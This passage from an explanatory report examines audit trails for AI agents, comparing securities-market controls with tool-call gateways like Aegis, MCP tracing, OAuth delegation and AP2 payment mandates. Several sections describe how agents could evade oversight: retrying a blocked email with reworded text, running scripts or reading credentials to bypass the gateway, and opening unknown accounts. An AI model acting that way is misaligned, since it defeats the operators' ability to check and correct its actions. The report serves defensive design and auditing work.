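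All of this happened on the compulsory route. Knight was a registered broker, its orders carried its own code, and the market access rule had been in force for a year. Its customer interface and order management system both checked for mistaken orders, but these checks came before SMARS, which generated the child orders. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight capped order prices at 9.5% away from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. The equivalent error with an AI agent would be to check the user's requests but not the tool calls the agent makes in response.

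Knight's records did not help its staff in time. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block new orders. Senior staff saw the positions grow on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, they could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from. Investigators later traced the fault to a single server, but staff had needed that information within minutes.

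In its yearly reviews, Knight never considered that SMARS might malfunction. The written description of its controls omitted a trading desk until July 2012, a year after the rule took effect. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

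According to the SEC, a second check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have averted the disaster. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and had already given Knight a far stronger reason to improve its checks. The case shows that a firm can send every action through the required route, generate accurate warnings and still lose control if the checks are in the wrong place and nobody is assigned to read the warnings. It doesn't show how many other failures the rule has prevented, since blocked orders rarely make the news.

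### Following an order between firms

The market access rule determines who is responsible for an order. To investigate manipulation, regulators also need to follow orders through several brokers and exchanges. For decades they sent brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets". The electronic version, which is still in use, covers only completed trades, not orders that a trader changed or cancelled. Those orders are the main evidence of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Separate audit trails covered parts of the market, but they often lacked common fields, so joining them was slow and prone to error.

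In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail. They reported it complete in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes a "daisy chain" of identifiers, in which firms report each event in an order's life and a central database links the reports. A simplified chain might look like this:

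```
Broker A   receives order A-17 from a customer
Broker A   sends A-17 to Broker B
Broker B   receives it as B-52
Broker B   sends B-52 to an exchange
Exchange   sells 600 shares of B-52
Broker B   cancels the rest
```

The database links A-17 and B-52 as the same order and gives all six events one identifier. An investigator can then trace the sale back to the customer, even though no single firm saw every step. This record is a delegation chain for orders, and it is more complete than the chains most agent software keeps.

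Putting events in the right order also requires clocks that agree. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists the clock standards in a rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and clocks used only for manual events within one second. They would check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. Two clocks that are each off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions would differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for a fast program to send 100 orders. Timestamps alone therefore cannot establish the order of events at two firms, so reconstructing it depends largely on the linked identifiers.

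The trail also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers and accounts. The original plan tied this code to names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC removed these details in stages between 2020 and January 2026, when it also allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data already collected. Regulators can still see that one customer traded through two brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This slows investigations, but a thief who copied the database would not get the names. Operators of AI agents face a similar choice about whether to keep personal details in their logs, because privacy law applies to those logs too.

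Critics had pressed for this change for years. The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called the trail a "honeypot" of investors' data (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The group found new support for its argument in July 2026, when the SEC's inspector general was investigating leaked case files (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

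The other complaint has been cost. In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, although cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Much of the increase came from higher volume. The plan assumed roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The trade group went to court over who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement. The SEC approved a new one in March 2026, which soon drew another challenge.

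On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail itself and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Much of the industry had already asked for public funding. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, blames the overruns on how the exchanges ran the system. FINRA wants to keep a consolidated trail, and in a June 2026 letter it called the trail's role in oversight "essential" (FINRA, 2026). These groups object more to how the trail is currently run than to the linking of orders, though a lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all.

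### Naming the algorithm

EU rules extend the record to decisions inside the firm. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/580, which took effect in January 2018, trading venues keep order records with two fields for who or what made the decisions. "Investment decision within firm" identifies the person or algorithm that chose to buy or sell, if the firm was trading for itself or managing a client's money at its own discretion. "Execution within firm" identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the order, for instance by choosing the venue. If a fund manager picks a share and a program picks the venue, the first field identifies the manager and the second identifies the program. Another field shows whether a client sent the order through a venue member's electronic access.

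A companion regulation, 2017/590, sets out how firms label their algorithms. Each label must be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version and never reassign it. When a person and a program both contribute to the execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. This prevents a firm from waiting until a trade goes wrong to attribute it to the algorithm.

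The label identifies an algorithm without explaining its choice, and it is only as accurate as the firm's knowledge of its own systems. Knight believed that its eight servers were running the same software. If it had labelled orders by the version it meant to install, the eighth server's orders would have carried the same label as the rest, and the record would not have shown that the server was running different software. This problem is worse with AI agents because an agent's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and any files it can rewrite, such as MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md. A label that covers only the agent's name or model would hide most of the changes an investigator wants to find.

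### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so a trading program cannot bypass its broker and send orders directly to the exchange. This restriction helps to enforce complete mediation. Most services that agents use, such as mail servers and GitHub, have no such restriction, so they don't reject an action for bypassing a company's gateway.

Another difference is that the gatekeeper in trading is a broker, who must register, keep records and open them to examiners. That is how the SEC could reconstruct events at Knight in such detail. Shambaugh had no comparable power over an anonymous operator, who held no licence that could be revoked.

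Orders are also much easier to check than most of what agents do. An order has a few fixed fields, such as the security, quantity, price and whether to buy or sell. Software can compare the price with the market and the total with a limit, whereas no numerical threshold could have caught the discount email.

Some of the trading rules carry over to AI agents. Many of Knight's orders would have looked reasonable one at a time, but their number caused the damage. The market access rule addresses this risk by covering duplicates and running totals as well as single orders. The AI Village had a milder version of the same problem, since harmless thank-you notes become spam when agents send hundreds of them. A checkpoint could have stopped the agents by counting their messages to strangers, without analyzing the content.

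Delay is also a much weaker objection for agents. Kairos adds about a millisecond to a network request, which would be a serious handicap in markets where the fastest systems respond in less time than that. A language model often takes seconds to produce its next step, so its user would not notice the added delay.

The trading model fits best where agents buy things or move money. A payment has an amount, a currency, a payee and an account, and banks already control who can submit one. An operator can set a daily spending limit that works like the capital threshold Knight lacked. For emails, file changes and scripts, the operator first has to define what counts as a mistake, and that will depend largely on what the user asked the agent to do.

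## Gateways that check and record tool calls

Aegis is an open-source gateway that applies an operator's definition of what counts as a mistake to every tool call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) treats the language model as untrusted because its own errors or a hostile document can lead it to request something harmful. The gateway therefore checks each call before it takes effect and records the decision.

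### How Aegis handles a tool call

A developer adds Aegis to an agent with two lines of code, which modify the software library that connects the agent to its model provider. Before a tool call runs, the modified library sends the tool's name and input to the gateway, a separate program, and pauses the agent until the gateway responds. Aegis supports 14 toolkits for building agents in Python, JavaScript and Go.

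The gateway then works through four steps:

1. **Extraction.** It collects every piece of text in the input, including text nested inside other data, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 pieces. If the input exceeds these limits, the gateway marks the call as suspicious.
2. **Scanning.** It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, one of which is personal data. The contents of a call count for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name cannot disguise a dangerous request.
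3. **Policy check.** It tests the call against the operator's rules, which are in a format that software can check. One of the paper's rules lets an agent read a database but not change it. A language model can help to draft rules from plain English.
4. **Decision.** It blocks a call that breaks a rule, holds a call for a person if the scan rated the risk as high or critical, and allows the rest.

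When the gateway holds a call, a reviewer sees the tool's name, the full input and the risks the scan found, then allows or blocks the call. The agent stays paused while the library checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. The paper does not specify what happens when the five minutes run out. An audit trail has to distinguish a timeout from a refusal, because only a refusal shows that a person judged the call.

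Aegis signs each entry in its record and links it to the previous one, so that later changes are detectable. According to the paper, the record includes the decision and the details of any review. But the sample code calculates the link and the signature from only the entry's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous link. If the working version does the same, someone with access to the database could change "block" to "allow" without breaking the chain. Including the decision and the reviewer in the signed part would fix this.

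One of the paper's examples resembles the supplier's discount email. In it, an agent tries to email a customer's social security and card numbers, and the gateway detects them and holds the message. The discount email contains no such numbers, and the scan has no pattern for discounts. The gateway might still hold it because the call includes the recipient's email address, which counts as personal data. But it would then hold all emails for the same reason, and the reviewer would have no particular reason to notice the discount.

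A rule written by the supplier could do better, within limits. In the paper's simplified code, the policy check receives only the current call's tool name and input. The rule could therefore refuse an email that names another client, but it couldn't refuse one because the agent had just read another client's record, since that was an earlier call.

### What the tests measured

Yuan and colleagues first tried Aegis on 48 attacks, which they selected themselves using published lists of risks and earlier test suites. Aegis blocked all 48. Even if these had been a random sample of possible attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, since

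$$0.94^{48} \approx 0.05$$

The team that wrote the patterns also handpicked the 48 attacks, so the miss rate against unfamiliar attacks could be much higher. The paper acknowledges that Aegis may miss new variants. Only two of the 48 attacks were in the category for sending data to outsiders, which is closest to the discount email.

The second test used 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads, sampled from workflows that resembled real use. Aegis raised false alarms on six of them, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that matched the same pattern, and an operator could make an exception for the tool involved. Without that exception, an agent that made 1,000 similar calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms.

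For the third test, the team measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls taking no more than 14.7 and 99% no more than 23.1. The paper's chart of the same test is labelled 8.1, 16.1 and 20.8, and the paper does not explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, the gateway ran locally. One in a distant data centre would add network delay, and a human review can add minutes.

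The tests are much better evidence about a gateway's speed than about how many harmful calls it would stop in practice.

### The fields a record needs

A harmful call that the gateway allows is one that somebody may later have to investigate, so the contents of the record matter as much as the blocking. In their formal model of an audit trail, Nian and colleagues describe each step of a run by its type, input, output, time and context. Context includes approvals, the chain of callers and the phase of the run. For the discount email, a useful record would look something like this:

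| Field | Entry for the discount email | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the call and the run | Call 018 in run 52, a retry of call 017 | Which steps belong together |
| Time | 10:06:06 | Whether the approval came before the email |
| Versions of the agent, model and instructions | Billing agent, version 14 | Whether a recent change explains the error |
| Person who asked, and any agents in between | Account manager, no other agent | On whose behalf the agent acted |
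| Tool and complete input | send_email, with the recipient and full text | What the agent tried to send |
| Source and type of the data | Customer database, a rival's terms | How the discount got into the email |
| Rule, its version and the decision | Approval rule, version 3, held | What the supplier allowed at the time |
| Reviewer, and the text they saw | Finance manager, second draft | Whether a person accepted this exact message |
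| Result | Accepted, with the mail server's message number | Whether the email left |

Aegis records much of this, but the requests in the paper's examples have no field for the source of the data, so an auditor could not use them to trace the discount.

Recording complete inputs also puts personal data in the log. Aegis includes code that replaces items such as card numbers with a label for the type of data removed. This protects customers if the log leaks, but an investigator could then see only that an email contained a card number, not whose it was. One compromise is to keep the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open, and to delete it sooner.

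### How one missing field affects every rule that needs it

Nian and colleagues state formally, as Proposition 1, why a missing field can leave compliance undecidable. Take a rule $\pi$ that software can check, such as "an email with customer data needs prior approval". Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check it, and $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply those fields, here the sending of the email and the approval. Let $\widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L})$ be the fields about step $s$ that survive in the log $\mathcal{L}$. If some field $f$ in $F_\pi$ is missing for all of these steps, the rule is undecidable from the log, written $\bot$:

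$$f \notin \widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L}) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

The proof takes one step because the paper counts a rule as decidable only if the surviving fields together include everything in $F_\pi$, and without $f$ they do not.

Suppose the supplier's log holds 50,000 emails with times and approvals but has no field that marks customer data. An auditor can't tell which emails needed approval, and another 50,000 entries in the same format would not help. If four of the supplier's ten rules depend on that missing field, an auditor can use the log to check at most the other six.

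The paper describes the result as consequential but not deep, which is fair, since it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". That definition is also rather strict. An email with a recorded approval satisfied the rule whether or not it contained customer data, so an auditor could clear it without the mark, and only the unapproved emails would stay in doubt. The proposition also no longer applies to a log once a single email is marked, although the other emails remain as doubtful as before.

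Even so, the proposition suggests that a practical way to design a log is to write the rules first and then list the fields each one needs. The operator has to do this before the agent starts work because, as Nian and colleagues point out, no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace in the surviving record.

### Refusals, retries and approvals

An auditor can recognise a retry that got around a rule only if the log also covers the attempt before it. Suppose the supplier's gateway refused the agent's first draft, and the full record looked like this:

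```
10:02:11  call 017  blocked    text names another client
10:02:40  call 018  held       retry of 017 with new text
10:06:05  call 018  approved   by the finance manager
10:06:06  call 018  sent       mail server accepted it
```

After the refusal, the agent may have removed the discount, or it may have kept the discount and deleted the rival's name so that the rule no longer applied. An auditor can tell which happened by comparing the two drafts, but only if the gateway stored the one it blocked.

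The log entry for the approval needs to identify the text that the finance manager read. Otherwise, the agent could change the email afterwards and send it under the earlier approval. The entry should also record whether the manager had seen why the gateway refused the first draft, because a manager who knew the reason bears more blame for approving the second draft than one who saw only that draft.

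Retries matter even when nobody has tried to get around a rule. A mail server may send an email to a client but lose its connection before confirming that it did. If the agent tries again, the client receives two copies. Unless the log links the two attempts, the agent appears to have decided to write twice, when the cause was a technical fault.

Nian and colleagues measure such omissions by both the share of a run's phases that the log covers and the amount of activity in the phases it misses. The second measure matters because a log that covers nine out of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

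### A scan of six agent projects

*Auditable Agents* gives only indirect evidence of how many existing agents keep records of this quality. It describes a scan of six open-source projects with Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's code for security flaws without running it. Agent Audit reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, the code passed the model's output to a tool without checking it first.

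These figures are only indirect evidence about audit trails, as the authors acknowledge. The program looked for weaknesses an attacker could use, not for missing approvals, times or callers. The authors reason that a project without basic security probably also lacks the more demanding features an audit requires. This is plausible, since an attacker who controls a tool may be able to falsify what it reports. But a secure project may still keep no record, and a gateway can keep an accurate record of a tool that is badly protected.

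The count also depends heavily on how many findings are real. Only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence tier. A later version of the program produced 680 raw findings for OpenClaw, and an automatic review classified 615 of those as probable false alarms. Most of the 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The choice of projects limits the result further. One of the six, MLAgentBench, is a test suite for research agents, and the scan included no commercial systems, which may have better records that outsiders cannot see. The scan is a reason to inspect an agent's code before relying on its log, but it does not show how many agents are auditable.

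### The Model Context Protocol

Aegis needs a separate connection for each toolkit it supports. A gateway is simpler to build if agents and tools already communicate in a common format, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

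In MCP, a program called a server offers tools to a client inside the agent's software. For example, a mail company might run a server that offers a tool for sending email. The client gets the list of tools from the server and passes on each tool call as a "tools/call" request, which the server carries out. A gateway between the client and the server can inspect requests to many different services because they share the same format.

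The release of 28 July 2026 made this easier for servers that agents reach over the web. Every request must now have headers, which are short labels in front of the message, for its type and for the tool it calls:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
```

A gateway can now refuse a tool call from the message's headers alone. Previously, it had to parse the whole message to learn which tool was being called, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also requires any server that reads the message body to reject the message if the headers and body disagree. Otherwise, a gateway might approve one tool while the server ran another.

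A server can also have clients copy selected inputs into headers, an option that the Agentic AI Foundation calls underrated. A gateway could use these headers to restrict a database tool to one region. They are poorly suited to inspecting an email, because the specification advises against copying personal data into headers, where other network equipment can read it. Headers therefore help a gateway direct and refuse calls, but the gateway still has to read the message itself to record the text of the discount email.

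### Following a call across systems

The July release also fixed the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, which let separate systems mark their records as part of the same piece of work. The main one is called "traceparent". The specification gives this example:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first long string identifies the whole trace, and the second identifies the step that made the request. The short numbers at either end give the format's version and some settings. If the supplier's agent, gateway and mail tool all save the first string, an investigator can find all their entries with one search. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a trace that follows a tool call through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next.

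MCP's trace identifiers resemble the linked order numbers in the US Consolidated Audit Trail, but stock market firms must report those numbers to a central database, while MCP's identifiers are optional and unsigned. A trace identifier alone does not show who made a request or whether anyone authorised it.

The same release removed sessions, another way to group calls, so that any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, a server could assign a session number, which the client then had to include in each later request. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client must send the request again with a new request number. One email may therefore appear in the log as two unrelated requests unless the operator adds trace identifiers or some other link.

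The release also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which still works but should not be adopted in new software. One reason Model Context Protocol gives is that Logging overlaps with mature tools, including OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs. The feature cannot be removed before the first release on or after 28 July 2027, according to the register of deprecated features from Model Context Protocol (2026). The loss to auditors is limited because Logging carries only the messages a server was written to send to the client. Those messages help with finding faults but do not guarantee a record of each action.

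OpenTelemetry does not guarantee a record of tool call inputs either. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, operators must choose to record the messages sent to a model, which include earlier tool calls and their inputs. An operator who keeps the defaults could have a trace that shows how many tokens the model used but not the text of the email. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as still in development, so the field names may change.

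### What the protocol requires

Technical standards distinguish what software "must" do from what it "should" do. Software that ignores a "must" does not conform to the standard, while a "should" is a strong recommendation that a developer can depart from for good reason. The July specification uses "should" for most of what an auditor would want:

| Item | Status | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
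| Headers for the request type and tool | Required over the web | A gateway can identify the tool |
| Request number | Required, but reusable after a response arrives | It is not a permanent name for an action |
| Name and version of the client | Recommended, self-reported and unverified | It is weak evidence of which software made the call |
| Trace identifiers | Optional | Records in different systems may have no link |
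| Client's log of tool use "for audit purposes" | Recommended | A client without a log can still conform |
| A person who can refuse a tool call | Recommended | There may be no approval to record |
| Time of the call and details of approval | No required field | The gateway has to add them |

The entries on logs and human approval come from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and those on request numbers, client names and traces come from Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). Servers must control access and limit the rate of calls, among other things, but the requirements listed for tools don't include keeping an audit trail.

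In September 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Duraphe welcomes the MCP release's support for central control over which agents can reach which company systems. But he argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, and that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did until an incident forces them to look.

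The criticism goes too far on tracing, because the July release does specify the names and format of the identifiers, but it is right about logging. The specification recommends a log without defining its fields, how long to keep it or how to protect it, so two companies can both follow the recommendation and end up with records that no one can combine.

It is less clear that MCP should settle all of this. A server cannot check whether a client keeps a log, so a firm requirement would be hard to enforce through the protocol. In an earlier 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed audit trails among the problems companies were running into, but expected to handle most of these through optional extensions to avoid burdening other users. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) prioritizes agent identity and delegation and does not mention audit trails. The next release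 is due in March 2027.

The case for stricter rules is strongest for message fields. If every request had to include a permanent identifier and a trace, auditors could at least match logs from different companies. Rules on retaining and protecting logs belong more naturally in contracts and laws, as in securities trading.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

The main objection to gateways is that they record only what passes through them, which is called the problem of complete mediation. Yuan and colleagues accept this and say Aegis does not protect against tool calls made outside the modified library. If the supplier's agent sends the email from a script, Aegis receives only the command that starts the script. Aegis also leaves the agent's existing code unchanged, so any passwords in it remain there.

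MCP doesn't remove this problem. The specification advises servers that run on the agent's own machine to take their credentials from "the environment", which usually means settings the operating system passes to a program. An agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read the credentials and contact the service directly. The November roadmap notes that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, which keep working for anyone who has a copy.

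The force of the objection depends on how many of the agent's other routes the operator can close, and at what cost.

The most direct remedy is to keep the keys only in the gateway and give the agent a credential that works only there. When the supplier does this, it also has to change the mailbox password, because any saved copies of the old one would still work. The gateway then holds the keys to every service the agents use, so an intruder who takes control of it gains access to all of them. This remedy also does not help with services that need no key, or with sites where an agent can open its own account.

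A firewall can cover many of those cases by blocking all connections from the agent's machine except those to the gateway and the model provider. This makes the agent much less useful if it has to search the web or download software. The operator can allow particular sites, but a site that the agent needs to read may also let it post. Sending web traffic through the gateway records more of it, but requires decrypting and storing a great deal of material that no one will ever need.

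Reconciliation is a way to check whether the first two measures worked. The supplier compares the emails in the gateway's log, $G$, with those that the mail server recorded for the agent's account, $R$:

$$R \setminus G = \text{emails that the server recorded but the gateway did not}$$

If the server lists 41 emails and 40 of them match entries in the gateway's log, the remaining one probably bypassed the gateway. The log should also be checked against the server's list, because an email that appears only in the log may never have been sent. The agent needs its own email account for these comparisons, since employees' emails from a shared mailbox would also appear in $R$. Matching emails by the message number that the mail server returns is more reliable than matching them by time.

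This check finds a bypass only after the email has gone, and staff must spend time explaining each mismatch. It also depends on the receiving service keeping complete records and sharing them. If the agent had opened a webmail account that the supplier didn't know about, emails sent from that account would be in neither list. Reconciliation is therefore useful alongside closed exits but doesn't replace them well.

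All of these measures make the operator more dependent on the gateway. If it fails, the operator must either stop the agents or let them act without checks. Stopping them keeps the record complete but can halt every task that needs an outside service, so the operator will face pressure to build an emergency bypass.

Spare copies of the gateway reduce the risk, and MCP's removal of sessions makes them easier to run, but they complicate the record. Aegis's sample code links each new entry to the latest one in a single database, so the copies would have to share that database or keep separate logs for someone to merge later. An operator who lets agents continue during an outage should at least record when the outage began and ended, because a missing entry from that period doesn't show that the agent did nothing.

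## Signed delegation and the record of who authorised an action

A gateway can log every call and still record the wrong caller. Services identify a caller by its access token, a piece of data that a login system issues and the caller sends with each request. If the supplier's agent reads the customer database with the account manager's access token, the database logs the account manager as the reader. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from Auth0, which sells login software, warns that such a log can suggest that "user X did Y" when an agent did it.

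Some companies instead give all their agents one service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Every entry then has the same name, as with the shared mailbox. Someone investigating the discount email would find a name that identifies no particular person, whereas the first arrangement would give them the name of a person who may never have seen the email.

### Impersonation and delegation

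OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf, for example when a calendar reads bookings from an airline. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a procedure called token exchange, in which software gives one token to an authorisation server and gets back another that works at a different service. The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives the person's rights and the service cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows the service that the agent is acting for the person.

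The request for the new token must include a "subject token", which identifies the person. It may also include an "actor token", which identifies the agent, and delegation is impossible without one. Even when the request has both, the authorisation server decides whether to name both parties in the new token. An operator who wants agents' names in the database's log therefore has to give each agent its own identity and set up the server to pass it on. A simplified token might then look like this:

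```
issuer:    supplier's login system
audience:  customer database
expires:   10:15
subject:   account manager
actor:     billing agent
```

Suppose that the billing agent leaves the sending of the email to a second agent. The second agent exchanges the token for one that works at the mail service:

```
issuer:    supplier's login system
audience:  mail service
expires:   10:20
subject:   account manager
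actor:     mail agent
  actor:   billing agent
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request, and the indented one handled the task earlier. The mail service can tell that the mail agent is calling for the account manager and that the billing agent was involved, but not what the account manager asked for or whether the billing agent passed the request on accurately. Jones and colleagues also bar the service from considering earlier actors in access decisions, because their names are "informational only". The mail service can therefore log the billing agent's involvement but cannot refuse the request because of it.

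The authorisation server writes this history, and the account manager does not sign it. That is usually good enough within one company, since the supplier runs the server. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the account manager's token would not automatically cancel the mail agent's. Short token lifetimes limit the harm, and a token in one of the standard's examples lasts only a minute.

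### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

A shop that sells to an unfamiliar customer's agent has no reason to trust the login system of that customer's employer. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, instead gives the shop signed "mandates" that specify what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google named more than 60 supporters at launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*.

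The current version, 0.2, covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Google released it on 28 April 2026, as PPC Land reported, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Two of the alliance's working groups are now responsible for turning it into a standard.

The documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, with a limit of $200 and an actual price of $199. With the user away, the purchase goes as follows:

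1. The user asks a shopping agent for the sneakers. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which lists the acceptable item, the quantity and the permitted shop, and an open Payment Mandate, which sets the $200 limit. They are "open" because no specific order exists yet.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both. The mandates include a key that only this agent can use, and they expire after an hour.
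3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs an order that states the item, the price and the return policy.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, one accepting this order and one authorising this payment. In the samples, the payment mandate follows the open mandates by 13 seconds and the checkout mandate by 19.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment credential for this purchase alone. The shop checks the checkout mandates against the order it signed, then requests payment.
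6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the order and signs a payment receipt. The shop signs a checkout receipt.

If the user is present, the open mandates are unnecessary, because the user sees the $199 order and approves the closed mandates directly.

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed order. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a document, and in practice any change to the document changes it. The mandates belong together if

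$$h_{\text{checkout}} = h_{\text{payment}} = H(\text{order signed by the shop})$$

where $H$ is the calculation and each $h$ is the hash stored in one of the mandates. If the shop changed the price to $249 after the agent had signed, the hashes would no longer match the order. The credential provider separately checks that $199 is within the limit and that the money is going to a permitted shop.

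The evidence for a dispute is deliberately split, so that the payment companies do not have to know what the user bought. From its own records, the shop can prove which item the mandate allowed and which order the agent accepted, but not that the user set a limit of $200. A bank that acts as credential provider can prove the limit, the amount and the payee, but not that the money was for sneakers. A card network that settles the dispute can use the shared hash to put the two halves together:

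| The user's complaint | What the documents can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | The trusted surface recorded consent to these sneakers for up to $200 | Whether the screen displayed the mandates correctly |
| "I paid too much" | The limit, the order price and the amount paid | Very little |
| "These are the wrong sneakers" | The item in the mandate and the item in the order | Whether the agent understood the request |
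| "They never arrived" | The shop accepted the order and the payment went through | Delivery |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to check this evidence, but not how long each party must keep its share, how others can obtain it or how to settle the dispute. A bank also has no automatic way yet to request the Checkout Mandate, although the specification states that one would be very useful.

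How well an open mandate proves the user's consent depends on whose key signed it. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the "user" key may belong to the company that provides the agent. The samples in AP2's *Payment Mandate* use such a key, named "agent-provider-key-1". A shop could use that signature against the company, because the company vouched for the user's consent. But if the user and the company disagree about whether the user consented, the company's signature is weak evidence. The other option is to sign with a credential from an outside issuer that the shop trusts, which gives the user evidence independent of the agent's provider. AP2 requires providers that sign for users to keep the key where the agent can't access it.

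All of this describes how the system is designed to work, not how real disputes have gone. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to examine and had to build their own. At the end of July 2026, a tracker by the software company Lumar listed early pilots but no verified production use by an outside company. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard whose current version dates from August, includes AP2 mandates as an extension that applies only if both the shop and the shopping platform support it.

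### Permission from an employer

Employers usually decide what an agent may access at work. By default, MCP requires each employee to authorise each server separately, and the resulting stream of consent screens was among companies' biggest complaints. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an extension to replace those screens was stable. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) describes the company's identity provider, which manages staff logins, as the "authoritative decision-maker" for access to MCP servers.

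MLOps Community's *MCP 2026–07–28* (2026) describes a process in which an employee signs in once. The agent's software then uses the token exchange from RFC 8693 to trade proof of that sign-in for a grant that works at only one MCP server. It exchanges the grant for an access token from that server's authorisation system. The identity provider applies the company's group and role rules when it issues the grant. The company gets a central record of access and can revoke an employee's access to all the servers in one place.

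The identity provider does not receive the agent's tool calls. Its log could show that the account manager's software obtained access to the mail server at 10:00, but only the mail server or a gateway could show that an email offering a discount was sent at 10:06. The identity provider's log may not show a decision by the account manager either. In an announcement by Okta, which sells such a system, an Anthropic employee explains that an administrator authorises a connection once for the whole organisation. That clearly records the company's consent, but does not show whether any given employee wanted the agent to use the connection.

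It is also unclear whether the record distinguishes the employee from the agent. The simplified request published by MLOps Community includes the employee's token but no actor token, so under RFC 8693 it is a request for impersonation. A token can also name the client application, but one application may run many agents. The extension has spread faster than AP2, at least among software makers. The Agentic AI Foundation says Claude, Cursor, Docker, VS Code and Zoom are among the clients moving to support it directly.

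*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service could then check that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. AP2 does something similar for purchases, while this proposal would cover any task. The paper does not test the design experimentally, and it leaves to future work much of the difficult part, which is turning a person's wishes into limits that software can enforce.

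### When the mandate is valid and the purchase is wrong

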